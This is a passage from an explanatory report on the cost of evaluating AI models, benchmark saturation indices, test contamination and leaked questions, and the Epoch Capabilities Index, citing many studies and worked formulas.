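Much of the variation comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and controls what information it gets at each step. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with one scaffold scored 42% and cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another scored 40% and cost $1,577, about nine times as much. With 300 tasks, the 2-point gap in scores is not statistically significant. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy the same or lower, though some of those results could be due to chance because the researchers ran each combination only once.

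PaperBench, in which agents reproduce machine-learning papers, shows how the running and grading costs compare. According to Hugging Face, running an agent built on o1 costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading with o3-mini adds $1,320. Grading by hand would cost about $13,900 if a person paid $50 an hour needed two minutes for each of the 8,316 criteria, so o3-mini saves most of the grading cost, though it doesn't reduce the cost of running the agent. Grading with o1 would cost about $16,600, which is more than grading by hand.

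### Cheaper scores and dearer tests

AI keeps getting cheaper, yet testing the newest models doesn't. Gundlach and colleagues explained this with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, and fitted this equation:

log(price of the run) = a + b × log( score / (1 − score) ) + c × time

The coefficient c measures how the price changes over time for models with the same score. The researchers focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For these, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on a set of practice problems for a school mathematics contest. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7, but it uses only 13 data points and its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen at all.

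Over the same period, the cost of running the model with the record score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. If testing today's best model costs $100, testing an equally good model a year later might cost $10 to $20, while testing the new best model might cost $300 to $1,800. The bill can rise even as the price per token falls if a slightly better score takes far more tokens. The rise in cost for record-holding models is less certain than the fall in cost for equal performance, because it is based on only five to seven models per benchmark. Across all the models in the data, the cost of a benchmark run stayed flat or rose.

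Most of the saving from waiting comes from newer models that reach the same score for less money. A particular model doesn't necessarily become cheaper to test. Gundlach and colleagues found that companies seldom change the price of an existing commercial model, although o3's price did fall by 80%.

In 2026, a full run of Artificial Analysis's main set of tests cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder. That was twice as much as for Claude Opus 4.8, for a score 5.7% higher. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1 and cost $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1. A later Artificial Analysis page lists GPT-6 Astra at $6.24 per task, with the same token prices. The model's score had also changed, so the company had apparently revised the tests. Costs from different versions of the set are therefore not comparable.

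An evaluator also has to choose the model's budget. Claude Fable 5.1 used 11 times as many tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, and its score rose from 58 to 66, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). METR distinguishes the score at a fixed budget from the budget needed for a fixed score, which is the figure a buyer with a simple task needs.

### Shortening a benchmark

An item that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, can't help to rank them. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes this precise. In its simplest form, an item that a model has probability p of solving gives this much information about the model's ability:

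information = p(1 − p)

If p is the probability of a correct answer to a question, p(1 − p) has a maximum of 0.25, at p = 0.5. At p = 0.99 it is about 0.01, so an evaluator would need about 25 such questions to learn as much as from one at p = 0.5. Many questions also duplicate each other. If models tend to get the same 140 questions right or wrong together, one of them can represent the rest.

Large static tests contain a lot of this duplication, and Hugging Face describes several studies that exploited it. Perlitz and colleagues (2023) cut the computing needed for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking. They ran every model on a short test and only the best on a longer one. Another project, tinyBenchmarks, estimated scores on MMLU's 14,000 questions from 100 of them, with an error of about 2%.

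An error of 2% is acceptable for telling a weak model from a strong one but too large for ranking the best models on MMLU, because their scores often differ by less than that. The largest savings therefore apply to comparisons that were already easy.

Agent benchmarks can't be shortened as much, because many have only 50 to 300 tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested a simple rule on eight of them, keeping only the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents had solved. On the seven benchmarks with enough such tasks, this removed 44 to 70% of the tasks and made a run about 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper, which Hugging Face rounds to 2 to 3.5 times. The eighth, a scientific programming benchmark, had only four tasks in that range.

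The shortened tests preserved rankings better than scores. In the hardest condition, where agents used a scaffold that had not been used to choose the tasks, the best selection methods ordered about 90% of agent pairs correctly but predicted scores on the full tests much less accurately. Keeping only the hardest tasks gave the worst results, because most agents failed them.

A high rank correlation across a mixed group of agents doesn't guarantee that the best two are in the right order, just as one very weak translation system can make a metric look better than it is. The rule left 21 tasks in the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, so the score of an agent that solves half of them has a standard error of about 11 points.

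Shortening a benchmark also requires paying for full runs to find which tasks to keep. Ndzomga estimates that running five to ten agents is enough to start with, and about 15 is enough for a stable choice. A full run of the 50-task test costs $163 for a typical agent, and the short version saves about $95 of that. An evaluator who paid for ten full runs to choose the tasks would recover the expense after testing 18 more agents on the short version. Published results for each task would avoid this expense, but most benchmarks release only total scores. The choice of tasks also becomes outdated when a much stronger model solves nearly all of them.

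### Repeated runs and different software

Agents often succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. Hugging Face reports that an agent's success rate on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it must succeed on all eight runs. If the agent had the same 60% chance on every task and the runs were independent, it would succeed on all eight runs for only 1.7% of tasks (0.6⁸). The 25% figure suggests that the agent solves some tasks reliably and others hardly ever, which a single run can't show.

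Running each evaluation eight times instead of once would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of testing one agent on PaperBench from about $9,500 to $76,000. The leaderboard's team has paused tests of new models to work on reliability.

More runs or more tasks are not always the best use of the money. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 attempts from 22 benchmarks to find out why scores vary. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. Leaving out the random variation in single attempts, it is roughly

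reliability = M / ( M + T/t + S/s )

M is the variation between models, T is how much the ranking depends on the choice of tasks, and S is how much it depends on the scaffold. The test uses t tasks and s scaffolds. If M is 1 and S is 0.5, a test with a single scaffold can't exceed a reliability of 0.67, however many tasks it has. A second scaffold raises that limit to 0.8.

On the real benchmarks, adding even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. The researchers projected that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from 0.44 to 0.75, and planning tests this way could cut the cost by up to 83%. Existing tests already rank complete products well, with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for a model together with its scaffold. Researchers comparing the underlying models still need tests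 with extra scaffolds, which a company buying the complete product can skip.

### When a judge pays for itself

Suppose an evaluator needs the precision of 1,000 expert labels at $20 each, a total of $20,000. With a judge that makes each label worth 1.5, about 667 labels are enough, which saves about $6,700 before the judge's own cost. In general,

net saving = L × N × (1 − 1/g) − J × c

where L is the price of a label, N the number of labels needed without a judge, g the gain in effective sample size, J the number of answers the judge scores and c the price of each score.

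The gain depends on having many judge scores. If the judge's scores correlate at 0.6 with the expert's, a gain of 1.5 requires judge scores for about 9,000 answers, the number the table assumes throughout. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Reading 2,000 tokens and writing 500 would cost about 5 cents, but about $1 if the model wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning first.

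| Price of a label | Gain | Price of a judge score | Saved on labels | Judge's bill | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1.5 | $0.05 | $6,667 | $450 | $6,217 |
| $20 | 1.5 | $1.00 | $6,667 | $9,000 | −$2,333 |
| $20 | 1.1 | $0.05 | $1,818 | $450 | $1,368 |
| $2 | 1.5 | $0.05 | $667 | $450 | $217 |
| $0.25 | 1.5 | $0.05 | $83 | $450 | −$367 |
| $67 | 1.5 | $1.00 | $22,333 | $9,000 | $13,333 |

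When labels cost $20 each and the gain is 1.5, the judge stops saving money at about 74 cents per score. It also loses money when it replaces crowdworkers who charge 25 cents. If the judge is no more reliable than the model it grades, the gain is at most two, so the evaluator can save at most half of the $20,000.

Using the judge also requires the model under test to produce 8,000 answers beyond the 1,000 the evaluator would have needed anyway. At 5 cents each, the extra answers cost $400. At $1.84 each, the average cost of an attempt on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they cost about $14,700, more than twice what the evaluator saves on labels. At that price, paying experts to grade fewer answers is cheaper unless the runs already exist. A benchmark with only 1,000 questions also can't supply 9,000 independent answers.

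Setting up the judge also takes staff time. If writing and testing its instructions costs $5,000, the saving in the $20 example is only about $1,200 for the first model and the full $6,217 for each later one. Each later model still needs its own 667 labels because the judge's bias may have changed. An evaluator who can afford all 1,000 labels might prefer to keep them and use the judge to reduce the standard error by about 18%.

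### Who can afford independent tests

A $40,000 evaluation is a minor expense for a company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model, but it may not be for a university group. Hugging Face calculates that comparing six agents on PaperBench, with three runs each, costs more than $150,000, and argues that the companies that build the models may become the only ones able to test them properly. Independent testers sometimes depend on those companies already. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, thank OpenAI for free use of its models for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

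Some useful tests are affordable. Running Humanity's Last Exam on Claude Fable 5 cost about $2,200 in June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A small group could pay for that once, but probably not for every new model at several effort settings. Sharing results would help more, because developers, universities and auditors often pay for nearly the same runs and then publish only a single score that nobody else can build on. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, has created a common format for publishing results for each test item.

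Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, gives a reason for public bodies to fund thorough tests of the newest models. These tests may cost millions of dollars a year, but the abilities they reveal soon become cheap enough for many people to use. By the time a small group can afford to test for an ability, it may be too late to prepare for its effects.

### The cost of a wrong score

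A cheap test can be a false economy if people act on its result. The most that a better test is worth to a buyer is

value = increase in the chance of choosing correctly × cost of choosing wrongly

Suppose a single run picks the better of two agents 70% of the time, and eight runs pick it 90% of the time but cost $7,000 more. The extra runs reduce the chance of a wrong choice by 20 percentage points. That is worth $12,000 to a buyer who would lose $60,000 by choosing wrong, but only $4,000 to a buyer who would lose $20,000, so the second buyer should settle for a single run.

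When failures are expensive, an error in a benchmark score can change which model looks cheaper. PitchBook (2026), which sells research to investors, compared two models on an office task and counted each failed attempt as a $17 cost, or about ten minutes of an employee's time. A Claude Opus model that succeeded 90% of the time cost $2.56 per finished task. Meta's Muse Spark, which succeeded 75% of the time, cost $5.83, although its computing was much cheaper. On these assumptions, a benchmark that put Muse Spark's success rate at 88% instead of 75% would make it look cheaper than the Claude Opus model.

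But spending more doesn't guarantee a better decision. Kapoor and colleagues paid for a full set of runs with a τ-bench scaffold, then had to discard the results when they discovered that the scaffold's instructions contained some of the test's own tasks. Some faults can be found at almost no cost by running an agent that does nothing. Such an agent passed 38% of the tasks in the original version of τ-bench's airline test, a fault that repeated runs with a real agent would not have corrected, however many there were.

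## What studies across many benchmarks say about saturation, 2022 to 2026

GLUE, MMLU and GenEval stopped distinguishing between the best models within a few years, but famous benchmarks may not be typical. Studies of dozens or thousands of benchmarks can estimate how common saturation is and whether some designs last longer than others.

### Record scores on 3,765 benchmarks

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) charted how record scores changed on 3,765 benchmarks for language and computer vision. The study took the scores from Papers With Code, a website that collected results from research papers. Its data end before the release of ChatGPT.

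Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates, so the researchers studied the shape of progress on 654 benchmarks whose records had at least five entries over at least a year. Some of these had several metrics, which gave 1,079 curves. The record kept rising on 460 curves (43%), rose early and then levelled off on 378 (35%), and stayed almost flat before a sudden jump on 241 (22%).

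The 35% is not a saturation rate because, as Ott and colleagues point out, a record also levels off when researchers lose interest in a benchmark or when current methods can't improve on it. They had no reliable ceilings for most benchmarks, so they scaled each curve between its own lowest and highest scores, which makes a benchmark that stalled at 40% look the same as one that stalled at 98%. The 241 curves that eventually jumped are a reason not to retire a hard test just because its record has been flat for a while.

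Papers With Code also probably missed most record scores. The researchers read 365 of the 7,595 papers that cited 20 of the datasets and found new records in 14. At that rate, about 291 of all the papers would contain new records. Papers With Code had results from 95 papers, about a third of that estimate. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could be from about 20% to 55%.

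### An index for 60 language benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues used a smaller and more recent sample. They listed the 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. From these, they kept text benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had up-to-date public scores, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. The final 60 benchmarks were between 1 and 114 months old. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each.

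The saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √( [ s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅) ] / √n )

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and n is the number of questions. The index is 1 if the models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The ordinary formula for the standard error divides by n, but this one divides by the square root of n, so a test of 400 questions gets the standard error of a test with 20. The researchers chose this because some of their benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and the ordinary formula would give those benchmarks standard errors close to zero.

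The choice has a large effect. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 88%.

| Questions | Number used in the formula | Standard error | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 (square root) | 9.5 points | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 100 (square root) | 4.2 points | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 400 | 400 (all) | 2.1 points | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 (all) | 0.4 points | 9.4 | 0.00 |

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when a benchmark's index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, including 14 where it was very high.

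They also tested six expectations about which benchmarks saturate faster.

| Expected to saturate faster | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests, compared with private ones | No clear difference | Only 4 of the 60 were private |
| English-only tests, compared with multilingual ones | Higher rate for English | The English tests averaged 49 months old, the multilingual ones 33 |
| Synthetic or mixed tests, compared with human-written ones | Expert-written tests did better, crowdsourced ones worse | The groups differed in age |
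| Multiple-choice and similar tests, compared with open-ended ones | No clear difference | 28 tests against 31 |
| Older and more widely used tests | Slightly higher rate for older tests, no clear effect of use | The age trend was not significant |
| Tests built from templates | No clear difference | Only 14 used templates |

A study of this size can easily miss a real effect. With 28 multiple-choice tests and 31 open-ended ones, a difference in saturation rates of less than about 25 percentage points would not be statistically significant.

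### How far the conclusions hold

The count of 29 depends on the square root in the formula. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead of its square root, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same bin, out of five. This change can only lower a benchmark's index, so at least 18 of the 29 must have dropped to a lower bin. When they ignored test size, 14 of the 60 stayed in the same bin, and when they compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth, 29 of the 60 did. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

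The problem appears in five benchmarks that the paper describes in detail. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures, using the full number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | Published index | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Index with all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
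| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 2.9 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | 4.2 | 0.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | 8.7 | 0.00 |

LiveCodeBench, a programming test, is classed as highly saturated although nearly three standard errors separate its first and fifth models. Using the full number of questions doesn't correct the groupings, because it would put MATH-500 in the low-saturation group even though its top five models score too closely to rank. To find out whether a benchmark can still rank two models, an evaluator should test the gap between their scores directly.

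One argument for the square root is that public scores also vary because of wrong labels, different prompts and different software, and adding questions doesn't remove that variation. An ordinary standard error leaves it out, so a gap of three ordinary standard errors on a public leaderboard is weaker evidence than it looks.

Akhtar and colleagues found that larger tests were less saturated, and they recommend using them. More questions do separate models better, but the index would be lower for larger tests even if the scores on large and small tests were equally close, because its formula includes the number of questions, n. In the first example, the index fell from 0.84 to 0.41 without any change in the scores.

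The researchers also write in the abstract that saturation increases with age. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Each group had about 20 benchmarks, so the difference amounts to two or three of them. In a statistical model that included age, size and many other properties, the effects of age and size were more consistent. The model explained 88% of the variation in the index, but the researchers measured this on the same 60 benchmarks they had used to fit it, so it may predict the index much less well for new benchmarks.

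The evidence on private tests is the thinnest. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues say under "Myth Busting" that private test sets do not prevent saturation. But if two of the four private benchmarks were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7 to 93%. Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether keeping a test private works. Privacy stops models from memorising the answers, but they can still learn the subject, as happened with FrontierMath. Saturation on a private test is therefore better evidence that models can do the task than saturation on a public one.

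Akhtar and colleagues report less saturation among expert-written tests than among other tests of similar age, but they acknowledge that age may still explain part of the difference. Expert-written tests can still saturate. Akhtar and colleagues classify MATH-500 as expert-written, and its index is 0.92. They also name ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that had resisted saturation, but a model has since scored 96% on its second version.

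### Writing tests that level off below full marks

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the index to seven writing benchmarks. Six were highly saturated, although most of their top scores were well below the maximum. But highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores.

Majumdar explains this with a mathematical limit. A request for a short story leaves out information about what the reader wants. Some of it, such as a preferred style, could go into the prompt. The rest has no fixed answer, because readers' tastes differ. No model, however good, can predict the desired text better than the available information allows.

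The limit is on how well a model can predict one particular target text, but many different stories can earn full marks on a writing test. A top score of 80% may only mean that the grader seldom gives more than 80%, which would make that the benchmark's practical ceiling.

The index is also poorly suited to ratings. Its formula assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, and Akhtar and colleagues say that scores from judges need a different estimate of uncertainty. Suppose the first and fifth models average 82 and 78 out of 100 on 100 writing tasks. The formula gives an index of 0.95. If each model's ratings typically vary by 10 points around its average, using the correct variance gives an index of 0.45, which is only moderate. Some of the saturation on writing tests may therefore come from the formula.

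### Four explanations for similar scores

Models can get similar scores because they have all learned the task, because their training data included the answers, because developers have trained them for that kind of question, or because the test is too small to separate them. Researchers can tell these explanations apart with further tests, but not from a single score.

| Explanation | New questions of the same kind | Changed or related tasks | A much larger test |
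|---|---|---|---|
| Real skill | Scores hold | Scores hold | Models may still tie |
| Memorised answers | Scores fall | Scores fall | Depends on whether the new items have leaked |
| Training for the format | Scores hold | Scores fall | Models may still tie |
| Too few questions | Scores vary by chance | Scores vary by chance | Differences appear |

Researchers often don't check whether differences in benchmark results could be due to chance. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, as cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026).

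Contamination can make a benchmark look healthy instead of producing a tie. If only one model has memorised the answers, the gap between it and the others grows and the saturation index falls.

### GSM1k, a new copy of an old test

The clearest way to detect memorised answers is to write a new version of the test with new problems, as Scale AI's researchers did in 2024 with GSM1k, which is modelled on GSM8K. The problem writers matched the number of steps in the original problems without using language models, and the researchers kept the new set private.

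A drop in scores on the new problems would mean little if they were harder, so the researchers checked whether they were. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In another test, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 new ones. Two language models trained before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both sets.

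*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* found that some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. For a model that scores about 80%, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so chance could explain a drop of 2 points but not one of 8. Nearly every version and size of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems.

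The researchers also measured how likely each model was to generate the text of the original problems. Models more likely to generate it tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that memorisation was part of the cause, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. Training on many problems that closely resemble those in GSM8K could also produce a drop.

Memorisation did not explain most of the models' success. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. The leading models of 2024 did about as well on them as on GSM8K, so their GSM8K scores of around 95% reflected real skill at school arithmetic. Either their developers had filtered the training data more carefully, or the models were good enough not to need the memorised answers. The researchers favoured the second explanation, because Mistral's largest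 model was the only one in its family with no sign of a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

### Leaked questions in the models of 2026

More recent evidence is less reassuring, though most of it comes from open models, whose behaviour and data outsiders can examine. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model five solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer.

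| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, fell from first place to last. It had copied a spelling mistake from one HumanEval problem, so there is little doubt that its training data included the test.

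The corrected averages exaggerate the effect of leakage, however, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2% after correction, but only 19.9% of the questions had not leaked. It solved about 86% of these, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it solved about 97% of the questions that had not leaked. Either ERNIE's real skill is much closer to the original score than to the corrected one, or it had memorised more questions than the strict rule detected. New questions in the style of GSM1k could show which explanation is right.

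The evidence on MMLU also suggests that contamination matters more for close rankings than for overall progress. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, examined 513 MMLU questions, classed 13.8% as contaminated, and estimated that contamination raised scores by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the subject. That is small compared with the rise in scores from 44% to about 90% since 2020, but larger than most gaps between the leading models.

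### Training data that resembles the test

Developers usually try to remove test questions from their training data by searching for matching strings of words. This misses questions that ask for the same thing in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for these reworded questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They searched 1% of the general text and all of the data for later training stages.

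They found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a competitive programming test. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. They also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, which the Olmo team has since removed.

The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One of its problems asks for a function that turns nested lists into a single list. Programmers often write this function, so any large collection of code will contain it, and a model that learns it there has learned something useful. The score is misleading only if the model can't solve problems unlike those in the test.

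Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. The model's accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. Training on other texts about similar topics had hardly any effect. When the reworded puzzles made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers estimated for real data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

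Olmo 3 did not improve on a different detective-story test. This fits the idea that it had learned the format, but it scored close to chance on that test before and after, so the test may have been too hard to reveal any gain. The researchers had also found nothing like MuSR in the data they searched. A model may gain more from its first examples of an unfamiliar format than from a few more examples of one it already knows.

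Private questions offer little protection against this kind of training, because a developer who knows the format can write thousands of similar problems. Changing the task is a better check. MaxxBench takes 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark and alters the requirements or the starting code. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop could come from the altered tasks being harder, since the comparison lacks the checks with people and older models that made GSM1k convincing.

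No single explanation fits all of this evidence. On school arithmetic, the best models had learned the skill, and their scores converged because little was left to solve. Leaked test questions and training for the test format can add from a few points to more than ten, enough to reorder models with similar scores. Small tests have too few questions to detect the differences that remain.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

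Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, and scores on a saturated benchmark are not comparable with scores on its harder replacement. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, connects old and new benchmarks through models tested on both. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index combines 41 benchmarks.

The method comes from item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. It estimates a capability C for every model and a difficulty D for every benchmark, together with a number a for how steeply scores rise:

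expected score = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−a(C − D)) )

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard benchmark both have an a of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark. A newer model scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one, and the latest model scores 73% on the hard one.

By the formula, a score of 88% puts the newer model 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty, and therefore 2 units above the old model. On the hard benchmark, the newer model's 27% puts it 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and the latest model's 73% puts it 1 unit above. The latest model is therefore 2 units ahead of the newer one and 4 ahead of the old one. It was not tested on the easy benchmark, but the formula predicts a score of 98% there.

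A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes two points on the scale, which *Frontier Lag* (2026) gives as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

The slope, a, affects how long a benchmark remains useful. If a is 0.5 per ECI point, the expected score climbs from 10% to 90% over about 9 points of capability, and if a is 0.2, it takes about 22. A steeper benchmark separates similar models better, but over a narrower range of capability, so it stays useful for less time.

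A common scale also helps when a benchmark changes. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on computer tasks, remove a task once every model in the latest generation solves it in all five attempts. This keeps the test informative but lowers every model's average score, so new scores are not comparable with old ones. The tasks that stay in both versions could be used to put the old and new scores on the same scale.

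The method shows long-term trends. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that estimated capability had risen in a roughly straight line over time, although the formula does not use dates.

### What a common scale can't repair

The index is only as accurate as the scores that go into it. If a model has memorised a hard benchmark, its inflated score raises its capability estimate. Other benchmarks will partly offset this, unless they have leaked too. Wrong labels can make the estimate too low. If they limit a model that answers every question correctly to a score of 94%, then with a slope of 1 the formula gives it a capability only 2.75 units above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it is.

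The method also can't recover differences that the tests don't measure. Going from 98 to 99% is about as large a step on the scale as going from 50 to 67%, so a few faulty questions on a saturated benchmark can hide a large difference in capability or create a false one. Once the best models score near the ceiling on every benchmark in the collection, only new, harder benchmarks can separate them.

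The index also needs enough results linking its benchmarks to one another. Anthropic computes its own version from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, a page from an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, explains that too few results connect these benchmarks with the public data for Anthropic's scores to be comparable with Epoch AI's. Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable, because the models may have had different prompts, tools or token limits. Epoch AI lists more comparable scores among the improvements still needed and calls the work an early attempt.

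A single number also doesn't show what a model is good at, since two models with the same index may differ widely in programming or mathematics. Fithian notes that combining many benchmarks makes the result harder to interpret. METR's time horizon at least refers to the length of a task, whereas a score of 155 has no such meaning. The index also covers only abilities that someone has built a benchmark for, so it can miss differences like the one Epoch AI's staff found between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on their own work.
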